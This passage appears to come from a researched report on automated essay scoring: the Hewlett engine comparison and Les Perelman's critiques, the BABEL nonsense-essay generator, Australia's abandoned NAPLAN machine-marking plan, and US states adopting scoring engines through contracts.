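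Question 2 is the exception. Its resolved score was the first reader's score, so the second reader and the engines were measured against the same score. The responses were also traditional argumentative essays of reasonable length. The second reader had higher exact agreement and QWK than all nine engines on both scores. For ideas and style, the second reader's QWK was 0.80, while the engines' ranged from 0.62 to 0.74.

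Besides question 2, the readers also did better than the median engine on questions 3 and 4, even though the higher-score rule favored the engines. The engines did not beat the readers in a fair comparison on any of the eight questions. Perelman called the evidence that people were more reliable "inconclusive" because he did not have the test essays. In a later report on Australia's plans, hosted by AEU NT, a branch of the Australian teachers' union, he also cited an analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, which he wrote refuted any claim that the engines had matched human reliability. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, one of the nine vendors.

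Perelman also objected that Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. Nine engines, nine scores and five measures gave 405 results, and some would look impressive by luck. This is a good reason to distrust claims about which engine was best on a particular question, but it matters much less for the medians. With 500 essays, an agreement rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could easily explain the one-point difference on question 6 but probably not the gaps of seven or eight points on question 2.

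### Length, and Shermis's reply

Perelman had already argued, in a chapter on the validity of machine scoring, that engines' agreement with human scores came almost entirely from essay length. In 2014 he applied the argument to the Hewlett data in an article, "When 'the state of the art' is counting words". According to a summary of the article in *Comparative performance of Artificial Intelligence Engines in scoring state assessments* (2018), by the Ohio legislature's Joint Education Oversight Committee, the number of words accounted for as much as 80 percent of the variation in machine scores on question 5, compared with just over 60 percent for human scores.

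The committee reasonably asked whether the stronger association was a defect, since a longer answer usually contains more evidence to justify a score, especially in a reading summary. Some of the gap between 60 and 80 percent would also appear with a good engine, because human scores contain random error unrelated to length and an engine's predictions contain much less, so the figures don't prove that the engines gave length more weight than people did. They still show that an engine could have done quite well on this question by counting words, which makes high agreement on it weak evidence of anything more sophisticated.

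Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that most of the criticisms were wrong, and complained that his critics did little research of their own. He conceded that he had not done a regression analysis, and said he had agreed to this condition in order to test the vendors' engines. He added that others could take the work further and that some of the data were already online. His reply does not answer the criticism about different standards. The condition is also troubling because it let the companies limit how researchers could analyze the results of tests on their own products, and because, according to Perelman, the original paper did not disclose it.

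Shermis's advice to the consortia was much more cautious than the publicity. In a passage that the Ohio committee quotes, he wrote that the best essay engines were ready, "pending additional validity studies", to serve as a second reader on high-stakes tests and possibly as the first reader on low-stakes ones. The engines could not yet tell whether a student had made a good argument. For high-stakes tests, he was recommending an arrangement that the GMAT had used since 1999, 13 years before he presented his study. It would have saved the consortia some money, but a human would still have had to read every essay.

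Shermis and Perelman also disagreed about which answers were easiest for a machine to score. A second Hewlett contest covered answers averaging 22 to 58 words, and the companies stayed out of it to protect their code. Human readers again agreed better with each other than with the software, and Shermis concluded that short-answer scoring needed significant further development. In *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith*, Perelman (2016) told Maryland's schools chief that machines appeared to be fairly accurate at scoring short answers for content, but he wanted people to read the essays.

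### The petition and the teachers' council

In March 2013 a group of writing teachers and researchers launched an online petition, "Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment". The blog Teaching and Learning in Higher Ed (2013) reported the launch that month. Thousands of people signed, including the linguist Noam Chomsky.

Sassi and Gere (2014) reprint the petition in *Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment*. The petitioners argued that computers cannot read, and so cannot measure reasoning, adequacy of evidence, clarity or truthfulness. They asked legislators to stop requiring machine scores for decisions such as graduation or teachers' pay, and test directors to stop using them, naming both PARCC and Smarter Balanced. They made separate demands of governing boards, schools, colleges and teachers. They also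 rejected machine scoring "even when procedures pair human and computer raters", which ruled out both the GMAT's arrangement and Shermis's recommendation.

Some of the petitioners' charges also apply to human scoring. They complained, for example, that machine scores correlate "hardly at all" with later writing performance. But in ETS's study of GRE applicants, a single human reader's scores were also only weakly related to coursework grades. A weak correlation is therefore nearly as good a reason to reject the timed essay as to reject the engine. Many of the petitioners might have been happy to drop the timed essay, but a state that was going to set one anyway still had to decide who or what should score it.

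The executive committee of the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) approved a position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, on April 15, 2013. It repeated several of the petition's points and added arguments about how machine scoring affects tests and schools. NCTE argued that engines score long pieces worse than short ones, which gives test makers a reason to set shorter tasks. Engines also reward the surface features that are easiest to score, which gives teachers a reason to concentrate on those features. Students, in turn, may conclude that their writing is not worth anyone's time. NCTE also argued that people and machines agree mainly because testing companies train people to score like machines, for instance by telling them to ignore whether an essay's facts are correct. If so, high agreement is a sign that human scoring has become narrow.

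As an alternative, NCTE proposed that teams of teachers assess portfolios of students' work, which would cover several kinds of writing and show progress over time. Portfolios would measure writing ability better than one timed essay does, but they would take much more reading. The consortia were considering scoring engines because they could hardly afford to pay people to read even the timed essays.

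### BABEL

The most effective piece of the campaign was the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, a computer program that Perelman built in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang from MIT and Milo Beckman from Harvard. A user typed in one to three keywords, and the program produced an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. Marketplace (2014) quoted the sentence "Teaching is the most cordially arrogant trope of mankind" from an essay that had earned 5.6 out of 6 on a grading tool marketed to schools.

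The work took four weeks, with one meeting a week. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the essays got high scores from all four engines the team could try, including e-rater and a classroom version of IntelliMetric. Pearson had already refused him access to its engine because he wanted to show why it didn't work. He submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater was the only scorer. Sixteen received a 6, the top score, and none received less than a 4. Fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. He reached that length by shuffling together paragraphs from two BABEL essays.

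It worked because e-rater, like Page's program, scored proxies for good writing. It judged vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of the words, and development and organization by the number and length of the essay's parts. These features usually accompany good writing, but not when a writer aims for them directly. Perelman compares this to a house with a library. The owner is probably well read, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

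The same weakness had appeared in 2001, when ETS invited experts to try to stump e-rater. According to NCTE's summary of that study, two human readers scored within a point of each other on 92 percent of the experts' essays, but e-rater scored within a point of the readers on only 65 percent. BABEL showed that a simple program could also fool machine scoring, without an expert to write each essay.

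Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for ETS's response, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, and confirmed the problem. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none as unusual. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence scored many of them lower, but still far too high. They also found that the values of e-rater's vocabulary feature for BABEL essays did not overlap with those for real essays. A person would find such values suspicious, but e-rater multiplied them by its usual weights and added the results.

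That peculiarity made BABEL essays easy to catch. The ETS team trained a filter on BABEL and real essays, and it sorted 41,260 new ones without a mistake. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or declared them unscorable. ETS planned to send flagged essays to a human reader. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, who describe the method in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023), hold a patent on it.

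ETS also replied that students are very unlikely to write like BABEL during a test, even from memory. It added that on the real GRE, the large gap between the human and machine scores would mean a second person would score the essay, and e-rater's score would normally be discarded. The second point is a good defense of the GRE, but it would not have helped a state that planned to let an engine score essays alone.

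Perelman agreed that no student could use BABEL in an exam, so he called the filter a solution to a problem that did not exist. He was concerned about students who pad their essays and memorize impressive words. ETS researchers had tested something like this by replacing up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the scores did not change. Perelman objected that this meant replacing only about ten words in a 200-word essay. Cahill and her colleagues acknowledged that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to detect than pure BABEL, although it was unclear how well such essays would fool a scoring engine.

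Perelman notes that ETS researchers found in 2012 that e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because students there memorized long, well-written passages that were somewhat off topic. That was only one possible explanation, but memorizing passages is a much more realistic way to game the test than using BABEL, and a filter trained on BABEL would presumably miss it. The same research found that e-rater scored African American test takers lower than human readers did. This gave some support to the petitioners' charge that machine scoring was unfair to minority groups, but the Chinese results did not fit their claim that engines discriminate against second-language writers.

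The problem BABEL exposed has persisted. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues, most of them ETS researchers, found that e-rater also had limitations when scoring essays written by large language models, and called for new features to capture deeper thinking.

### What the consortia decided

Smarter Balanced had begun to scale back its plans for machine scoring before the petition attracted much attention. In March 2013 Jacqueline King, one of its directors, told Inside Higher Ed that the consortium no longer expected to score everything by machine. "The technology hasn't moved ahead as fast as we thought," she said. People would score 25 percent of the written answers in mathematics, 40 percent of those in reading and 40 percent of the writing section, leaving most of the writing to machines.

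*Should Common Assessments Use Computers to Score Writing?* (Gewertz, 2013) reported that both consortia said in April they would wait for the results of their pilot and field tests before making a final decision. Joe Willhoft, the executive director of Smarter Balanced, said that people would score all of its pilot answers. Programmers would train an engine on some of those answers and check it on the rest, which Smarter Balanced called the "validity set". Researchers would call this a test of agreement, much like the Hewlett study, and it could not establish validity. Smarter Balanced officials were fairly confident that an engine would succeed with conventions, organization and style, but less confident that it could judge how well a student had used evidence from the reading.

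## 2015 to 2018: Australia plans machine scoring for its national test and abandons it

Australia was also moving a national test, the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN), onto computers. Every year, students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 (roughly ages 8 to 15) are tested in reading, writing, language conventions and numeracy. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) runs NAPLAN for the federal, state and territory education ministers. No student repeats a year because of NAPLAN, but schools care a great deal about their average scores because they are public.

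In the writing test, each student writes either a persuasive essay or a story. Markers score it on ten criteria: audience, text structure, ideas, persuasive devices (character and setting, for a story), vocabulary, cohesion, paragraphing, sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. Each criterion has its own scale, such as 0 to 6 for audience and 0 to 2 for paragraphing in a story. The writing mark is the sum of the ten scores, but schools also receive the separate scores and are supposed to use them to decide what to teach.

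Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, in *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, estimated that the test produced about 900,000 writing scripts a year. Marking them took several months, and up to 30 percent of the markers were novices who needed considerable training and monitoring. Students sat the test in May, and critics complained that the results came too late in the school year to help with teaching. If students took the test online, a computer could score reading, language conventions and numeracy as they worked. ACARA promised first results within three weeks to schools that moved online, and thought it might eventually cut the wait to several days. Writing was the obstacle to faster results. In 2014 the federal government provided A$24.7 million for the online program, which ABC News said included research on machine scoring.

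### Four engines and one essay question

ACARA published its first results in *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* in November 2015. It had hired four companies from the Hewlett demonstration. Measurement Incorporated supplied PEG, the descendant of Ellis Page's program, Pearson supplied the Intelligent Essay Assessor, and Pacific Metrics supplied CRASE. MetaMetrics supplied the Lexile Writing Analyser, which measures how complex a text is and needs no training on answers to the question.

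The essays came from a 2012 pilot in which students in all four year levels typed persuasive responses to the same question. Two groups of markers scored every essay. The companies received 1,014 essays with both sets of scores, then scored another 339 without seeing the markers' scores. ACARA reported how closely each engine's scores on each criterion correlated with the markers'. The table compares the four engines with the second marker, using the first marker's scores as the standard for both.

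| Criterion | Second marker | Four engines |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Text structure | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Ideas | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Persuasive devices | 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Cohesion | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Paragraphing | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Punctuation | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
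| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

ACARA concluded that all four engines had matched the markers on every criterion, with no statistically significant differences. This is nearly right, but one engine did worse on punctuation. Its correlation was 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.70), compared with 0.77 (0.71 to 0.81) for the second marker, and the intervals do not overlap.

For the total score, QWK was 0.79 between the two markers and ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 between an engine and either marker. No significant difference was found, but the intervals were so wide (0.63 to 0.87 for the two markers) that a moderate difference between people and engines could easily have gone undetected.

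A bigger problem is that eight-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds had answered the same question. The Year 3 essays averaged 118 words and the Year 9 essays 371, and the median scores were 19 and 33. A program that could only estimate a student's age from the essay's length would therefore have correlated quite well with the markers. Wide differences in ability also raise the correlation between human markers, but they still make this an easy test for software.

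ACARA planned to test more students, more questions and narrative writing, and to study whether machine scoring changed how students wrote or how teachers taught. Its chief executive, Robert Randall, said in The Educator's *Automated essay scoring ‘as reliable as human markers’* that this research would come before a final decision on the approach for 2017. But ACARA had already written that scoring engines were effective enough for "a central role" in the move online. By August 2016, according to ACT Hansard (2016), a speaker in the Australian Capital Territory's legislature was saying that machines would score all the NAPLAN tests, including writing.

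### Twelve questions and one engine

The larger study used only CRASE. Students wrote 11,674 scripts, 6,466 on four questions in 2015 and 5,208 on eight more in 2016. Eight of the questions were persuasive and four were narrative. Most questions were now meant for either younger or older students, but each was still given to three year levels so that the scripts would cover the full range of scores.

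For the 2015 questions, two groups of experienced markers scored every script, and a team of marking supervisors scored it again. Lazendic and his colleagues treated the supervisors' scores as the "true" ones and trained the engine on them. They used about a third of the scripts for training, a third for validation and a third for the final test. On each criterion, the engine had to meet three standards:

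- its average score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average
- its exact agreement with a person could be at most 5 percentage points below that between two people
- its QWK with a person could be at most 0.10 below that between two people

With ten criteria per question, the engine faced 40 tests of each kind on the 2015 questions and 80 on the 2016 ones.

| | Average score | Exact agreement | QWK |
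|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions, 2015 | 39 of 40 passed | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Eight questions, 2016 | 78 of 80 passed | 67 of 80 | 74 of 80 |

Lazendic and colleagues concluded that the engine was as consistent as very experienced markers on 11 of the 12 questions. The exception was a story question that people had also found hard to mark. The researchers blamed most of the other failures on small samples, since a third of the scripts on a 2016 question came to only about 200. ACARA raised its next field trial to 1,000 scripts per question. Small samples could plausibly explain the failures on rarer scores, but some of the failures were large. For paragraphing on one story question, two people gave the same score 88 percent of the time, while the engine and a person did so only 76 percent of the time.

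The standards also let an engine pass even if it was slightly worse than a person on everything. CRASE generally did better than that. On a story question for Years 3, 5 and 7, its scores can be compared with those of a marker it had not been trained to imitate. It agreed exactly with this marker more often than the second marker did on six criteria and less often on four. Surprisingly, it did better than the second marker on ideas (60 percent against 54) and character and setting (61 against 54), and worse on punctuation (56 against 61) and paragraphing (70 against 74).

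This resembles Page's result with creativity, though most critics of machine scoring would have predicted the opposite. In both cases, the human markers agreed less on the qualities that seem hardest for a machine to judge, so the second marker was easier for the machine to beat.

Several details in the study should have worried ministers more than the overall agreement did. On one persuasive question, the supervisors gave 2 percent of scripts a 5 for audience, and the engine gave none. The researchers attributed such gaps to the engine having few top scores to learn from. That is probably true, but the best writers could still have lost marks. The engine's ten scores also rose and fell together more than the markers' did. The researchers noted that this made no material difference to the totals, but it matters to a teacher who wants to know whether a class is weak on ideas or on cohesion,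 which is largely why NAPLAN has ten criteria.

ACARA's *Review of the NAPLAN writing marking rubrics* (2020) found evidence suggesting that human markers also commonly used scoring patterns across criteria instead of judging each one separately. An engine trained on their scores would learn those patterns, and CRASE seems to have exaggerated them.

Total scores correlated at about 0.86 between two groups of markers and 0.85 between markers and the engine. The researchers converted these figures to "explained variance" of 0.93 and 0.92 and compared them with the test's reliability of 0.95. This appears to be a mistake, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 0.74 for the markers and 0.72 for the engine, while 0.93 and 0.92 are the square roots. The error raises both figures by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison between markers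 and the engine, but it makes both kinds of NAPLAN marking look more consistent than they were.

ACARA also tried to trick the engine. Staff made 84 altered versions of essays and had them marked along with the originals. They counted a change only if the total moved by more than four points or a criterion by more than one. Of the 46 scripts altered to earn undeserved marks, 11 gained marks from the engine and 10 from expert markers, with five gaining from both. So the engine was about as easy to fool as a person, at least with these tricks, although some of the altered scripts were in its training sample, which makes the test less convincing. But a consistent weakness in an engine is more dangerous than an occasional human lapse, because every student can exploit it. Repeating paragraphs in a good but short script raised the engine's score but not the marker's. ACARA planned to flag such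 scripts for experts to read.

Human markers do other work that an engine would have to take over. They could treat "cst" as a typing slip for "cat", while one version of the engine counted it as a spelling error. More seriously, markers flag scripts in which a child seems to describe abuse or self-harm. Pacific Metrics had a prototype filter that caught most of the scripts the markers had flagged, but the researchers wrote that it needed more work. If no person read the essays, a disclosure that the filter missed could go unnoticed.

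The study had no results for different groups of students because the samples were too small. It also left out very remote schools, and the 2016 sample came only from metropolitan and provincial schools. The researchers recommended another study with enough students to compare groups, preferably using scripts from the real test.

### Perelman's report

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, the union for public school teachers in Australia's most populous state, had opposed the plan from the start. Its president, Maurie Mulheron, told The Educator in 2015 that having computers mark children's extended writing reflected an "appalling psychology". In 2017 the union hired Les Perelman, the retired MIT writing director who had attacked the Hewlett study and helped build the BABEL nonsense generator. Perelman writes in *Reports and media coverage* that the union asked him to respond to ACARA's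 2015 study and set out the main arguments against the plan. His response therefore argued the union's side, but most of its points can be checked.

The easiest to check is about the Hewlett study. ACARA had written that every engine there agreed with human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other. The study's results show that this is false. Perelman used the example of the Lexile engine, which had the worst results of the nine engines and did worse than the human readers on nearly every measure for every question. ACARA had also ignored the final, peer-reviewed version of the study, in which Shermis was much more cautious.

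Perelman's most interesting argument also concerns Lexile, which did well on audience and ideas even though it took no account of the question students were answering. ACARA's website had attached special significance to the engines' success on such "creative" criteria. But if an engine can match human markers on ideas without taking the question into account, then matching them is poor evidence that any of the engines can judge ideas. ACARA might reply that Lexile's results only show how well text complexity predicts a marker's score, but that would concede that an engine can match markers without judging ideas.

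He backed this up with a 2010 paper in which senior staff of ETS and Pearson, both sellers of scoring engines, wrote that the engines were not good at assessing the logic of an argument or whether its ideas were well founded. ACARA had also cited Yigal Attali, an ETS researcher, for advice on validity. Perelman pointed out that Attali thought engines should complement human scoring, not replace it, because a machine that can't read an essay can't assess the quality of its argument.

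Other objections concerned how thin the study was. It used a single persuasive question, 339 test essays and a convenience sample, made up of students who happened to be available rather than chosen to represent the country. NAPLAN had since introduced separate questions for younger and older students. ACARA had let each company choose how to present its results, and Perelman asked whether this was meant to avoid comparisons. He also found that the figures for Lexile in one table did not seem to match those for any engine in another. ACARA had promised larger studies, and Perelman complained that there was "no explanation" of why it never carried them out.

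Perelman was wrong on this last point, but it was hardly his fault. ACARA had collected the scripts for the larger study in 2015 and 2016, but according to its *Research and development* page, it did not release the report until early 2018, several months after he wrote.

Some of Perelman's other arguments have less to do with ACARA's engines. He reported that e-rater's grammar checker had flagged 62 errors in 5,000 words by Noam Chomsky, none of them real. But e-rater was not one of the four engines, and a feature that produces false alarms can still predict scores fairly well. Perelman explained that he used e-rater because the other companies no longer gave academics access. This is a fair reason, and ACARA did little to help in its later report, where it treated the details of CRASE's 26 features as commercially confidential. He also objected to the term "cognitive interview", which he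 associated with police investigations, although test developers use it routinely.

Perelman did not think that adding a human marker for every script would solve the problem. He argued that students would know half their score came from something that could not understand them, and would write to raise that half. Like the National Council of Teachers of English, he expected teachers to teach whatever the engine rewarded. ACARA had said in 2015 that it would study such effects, but the larger study did not examine them.

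He finished with a list of conditions for using an engine at all. ACARA's larger study, when it came out, met some of them.

| Perelman's condition | What ACARA's larger study offered |
|---|---|
| Evidence on narrative writing | Four narrative questions, with poor results on one |
| Evidence on the new questions for younger and older students | Results for both |
| Evidence that an engine can score ten separate criteria | Good agreement on most criteria, but scores that moved together too much |
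| Evidence that the engine measures the right qualities | Statistical comparisons and 84 altered scripts |
| Extensive tests for bias against linguistic groups | None |
| Checks on students' typing and computer skills | None, though ACARA studied devices separately |
| More transparency, preferably with independent investigators | None, and Pacific Metrics did most of the statistical work on its own engine |

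The most serious gap in ACARA's two studies concerned bias. Perelman had cited American evidence that e-rater scored some groups higher or lower than human markers did, and neither study could rule out similar differences in Australia.

### The ministers change their minds

By the time Perelman wrote, technical failures in trials of the online test had led governments to delay its start from 2017 to 2018. The Education Council, where federal, state and territory education ministers met, had also decided in December 2016 that Year 3 students would keep writing with pen and paper. It wanted more research on the effect of having them write online.

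On September 15, 2017, the Education Council agreed "in principle" that a computer and a person would both score every writing script that students typed in 2018. Its *Communiqué* (2017) presents this as a way to protect the integrity of marking during the move online. The ministers wanted a detailed proposal on costs and funding by December.

The plan was quite conservative. Stanley Rabinowitz of ACARA, one of the researchers on the larger study, promised that a person would mark every student's essay. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reported that a senior marker would settle any differences between the person's mark and the engine's. ETS had used e-rater on the GRE in a similar way from 2008, and the plan seems unlikely to have harmed many students' scores. But Rabinowitz also said, in remarks quoted in The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*, that the purpose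 of the comparison was "to prove" that the computer could mark as reliably and validly as a human. Critics could reasonably wonder what would happen if the comparison showed that the computer could not.

Perelman's report, dated October 1, gave the union an expert's detailed attack on the evidence, which it had lacked. Newspapers covered the report, including The Armidale Express, which quoted his warning that machine grading would be "extremely foolish" until the missing studies were done. Perelman had written in his conditions that at least one engine "appears" to overscore one linguistic group and underscore another. The NSW Teachers Federation turned this into a stronger claim, writing in *Opposition to NAPLAN Online and robot marking grows* (2017) that overseas evidence "shows robot marking discriminating against some social groups".

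Soon afterwards, according to iTnews, the Fairfax newspapers revealed that New South Wales had ruled out machine scoring. The state's education minister, Rob Stokes, and the federal minister, Simon Birmingham, were both Liberals, so this was not simply a Labor government siding with a union.

In December 2017 the Education Council dropped the plan for engines to mark NAPLAN writing. It published no communiqué from the meeting, and the public learned of the decision only in late January 2018, when the council's chair, Susan Close of South Australia, released a statement. Any change would depend on further research and a decision by the council. ACARA still maintained that machine scoring could be viable, but said that "concerns still exist for some stakeholders". The NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* urged teachers to stay "alert", because Mulheron expected companies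 to try again.

### Why they dropped it

According to iTnews, ACARA said the ministers had made the decision to "allay" concerns. It is unclear from this which concerns mattered most and why they prevailed only in December, so any fuller explanation involves some guesswork.

The timing counts against weak evidence as the reason for the cancellation, although it is the most respectable explanation. The ministers had supported double scoring in September, when the only published Australian study was the weaker one from 2015, and the evidence for CRASE had improved since then. Their statement said that any change would require further research, but they cancelled the best available way to do it. Double scoring would have produced human and machine scores for real tests from many more students, which was almost exactly what ACARA's researchers recommended for checking whether the engine was fair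 to different groups.

The union clearly mattered, and ACARA's reference to "some stakeholders" fits the union better than anyone else. But the union had been complaining since 2015, and the ministers still agreed to double scoring. Perelman's report changed the argument in October by giving opponents specific errors to cite. ACARA could have answered about half of his objections by publishing its larger study that month, and it is unclear why it didn't.

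The documents contain less evidence of distrust after the failed trials. In its full statement, reproduced by the IEU, a union for staff in independent and Catholic schools, the council said that ministers were still committed to the online test and welcomed its faster results. If they had lost faith in the technology generally, they would presumably have postponed the whole online test. The failures may still have made them less willing to take on a second controversial change at the same time.

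Australia's federal structure probably explains more. Perelman describes machine scoring as a "unilateral" project of the federal minister and ACARA, but the September communiqué shows that the states had a say and had agreed to go ahead. A single large state could seriously damage the plan by refusing, because NAPLAN exists partly to compare students across the country, and it would have been awkward to mark essays one way in New South Wales and another in Victoria.

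Cost probably mattered too, although no published document gives the figures. Double scoring would have cost more than human marking alone and produced results no sooner, because a person would still have had to mark every essay. Results would have become faster and cheaper only if ministers later removed most of the markers. In December they were asked to pay extra for a trial that the biggest state and its teachers opposed, as part of an online program that was already in trouble.

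New South Wales's refusal seems the most likely immediate cause of the plan's abandonment. Perelman and the union made it easy for the state to refuse, and double scoring offered the other ministers too little in the short term to be worth a fight.

### NAPLAN writing in 2026

The decision appears to stand. The Education Ministers Meeting has since replaced the Education Council, but neither the ministers nor ACARA seems to have announced a return to machine scoring. ACARA's research page still lists the report released in early 2018 as its additional work on the subject, and ministers do not appear to have commissioned the further research their statement mentioned.

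Ministers still want faster results. Christian Schools Australia's *Education Ministers Meeting* (2021) reported that they had asked ACARA to explore holding the test earlier in the year and returning results within two weeks. The test did move to March, but ACARA (2026) told schools to expect preliminary writing results only from June 2026, because writing "takes longer to mark". Preliminary results in everything else were due by the end of April.

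The 2026 writing test also showed that online tests carry risks even when people mark them. On March 11 a fault stopped students from logging on. ACARA's *Update on NAPLAN 2026 testing* (2026) includes an apology and says that testing resumed later that morning. The Nightly's *Parents told to interpret NAPLAN writing results with care* (2026) reported that ACARA added a warning to the writing results of all students in Years 5, 7 and 9. ACARA also agreed not to report average writing scores for schools in New South Wales and South Australia.

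The Education Ministers Meeting's *Communiqué* (2026) records that in July the ministers asked senior officials for advice on a pen-and-paper writing test, citing emerging evidence about the effect of screens on cognitive development. They also planned to discuss the use of AI in schools, but the communiqué doesn't mention machine scoring. In August ministers were considering pen and paper for Years 5, 7 and 9, according to The Educator's *Australia rethinks classroom screen time as scores slide*. Year 3 students already write by hand. ACARA's engines all worked on typed essays. Some newer generative models can read handwriting, but if the test returned to paper, ACARA would have to start its research almost from scratch.

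By November the debate had narrowed to Year 5. According to 4BC's *NAPLAN U-Turn*, ministers discussed returning the Year 5 writing test to paper by 2028, and Queensland's education minister, John-Paul Langbroek, warned against rash bans on screens.

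## 2015 to 2022: American states let machines score most essays

No American state needed other states' agreement to let machines score its essays. In Australia, ministers had to agree with one another before an engine could score NAPLAN, and New South Wales's refusal was probably enough to stop them. An American state's education department hires a company to run its tests, and the company usually arranges the scoring too. Smarter Balanced, one of the two Common Core consortia, left its member states to hire their own contractors, so states that shared a test could make different choices about who or what scored it. A department could adopt machine scoring by signing or amending a contract, usually without a separate public vote.

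### Adoption by contract

*Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a guide for state education agencies, describes two ways that AI enters a state test. The state can ask for it in a request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid, or negotiate it later with its contractor as a "change request". The contractor does most of the technical work in both cases, so Lorié and Dadey want state officials to learn enough to judge what companies offer them.

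The main attraction of machine scoring is its lower cost. Human scoring is one of the largest expenses in state testing. Lorié and Dadey cite a figure of about $8 per student for scoring the state samples in reading and mathematics on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal test. At that rate, a state with half a million test takers would pay about $4 million a year.

Because states adopted machine scoring through contracts, even specialists seem to have had a poor idea of how widely it was used. In May 2018 testing experts told the Boston Globe that few states used it (Vaznis 2018, reposted as *AI Making the Grade in Massachusetts*). In August 2019 Todd Feathers reported in Vice's *Flawed Algorithms Are Grading Millions of Students' Essays* that a survey of states had found at least 21 using an engine as the primary or secondary scorer. Only three of them also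 had a person score every essay. In the other 18, people checked between 5 and 20 percent of essays.

A check of that size is good for monitoring an engine but does little for individual students. If a state has 100,000 essays and people rescore a random 5 percent, the 5,000 comparisons are enough to estimate how often the engine and people disagree. But if the engine has badly misjudged 1,000 essays, the sample will include only about 50 of them, and the other 950 or so students will keep their wrong scores. Routing can do better if the engine can flag its doubtful scores. New Hampshire typically sent 15 to 25 percent of essays to people because the answers were unusual or for other reasons, according to *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024).

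Nobody seems to have repeated the Vice survey, so any count for 2025 or 2026 is rough. Pearson's undated web page *Automated Scoring* lists 13 states that use scoring engines: Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Illinois, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin. Ohio, Texas, New Hampshire and Massachusetts have also used them, which brings the total to 17, but some of Pearson's 13 may have stopped and other states are probably missing from this count.

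Counting the states that use scoring engines also misses a more important change, which is that people read fewer of the essays. Florida began using an engine in 2014, but until 2022 it used the machine's score only to check the human one, much as the GRE did. The Eagle Eye, a student newspaper, reports that the engine has since become the main scorer and that people no longer read most essays. New Jersey also stopped having both a machine and a person score every essay. A survey would have counted both states as users before and after these changes.

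Companies also changed the engines. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), whose testing business later became Cambium Assessment, supplied the tests in Ohio and Utah. Lorié and Dadey write that Cambium has used language models in its scoring since 2020, configured to classify answers rather than generate text. They cite research in which such engines reached an average QWK of 0.78 to 0.83 on the eight Hewlett questions, compared with about 0.75 for the median engine of 2012. The improvement is modest, and the newer engines were not tested on exactly the same essays. Lorié and Dadey also repeat the claim that the older engines could agree with people as well as people agreed with each other, citing Shermis and Hamner. Perelman's criticisms of that comparison seem to have done little to reduce its influence on advice to states.

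### Utah

Utah began using computers to grade essays on a state test in 2009 (Popular Science, 2012), and in 2014–15 it included a scoring engine in its new testing system, SAGE. People continued to review about 20 percent of the essays. Cydnee Carter, the state's assessment development coordinator, was unusually open about what went wrong.

*Robo Grading Student Essays Is Garbage* (Ravitch, 2018) quotes an NPR report in which Carter said that one student had filled a page with the letter "b" and received a good score. Others had written one strong paragraph and pasted it four more times, or padded their essays with long quotations from the reading passage. The company updated the engine to catch each trick, and Carter thought it was now catching most of them.

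None of this required a tool as elaborate as Perelman's BABEL generator. Repetition had also fooled e-rater and CRASE, but each company builds its own engine and keeps the details private, so Utah had to learn from its own students about a problem that others in the industry already knew about.

Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018* describes two flags that AIR added for 2017–18. One marked essays in which at least 70 percent of the text came directly from the reading passages, and the other marked those in which at least 70 percent was the same text repeated. On the end-of-year test, a flagged essay went to a human scorer, and the student received the lowest score only if that scorer confirmed the flag. The district told teachers that the change had shown how much students struggled to use evidence from a text, and it recommended practice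 in quoting a source and then elaborating on it.

Utah's savings were interrupted when the state revised its English standards. Jordan School District's *RISE Changes 2024-2025* (2024), an update on SAGE's successor, says that automatic scoring would resume in 2025–26. New Hampshire similarly went back to human scoring for a year in 2024, because teachers had helped develop new writing prompts, including some for narratives, and Cambium's engine had no scored answers to train on. An engine trained on particular questions saves the most money when a state keeps using them, which gives the state a reason not to improve them.

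### Ohio's zeros

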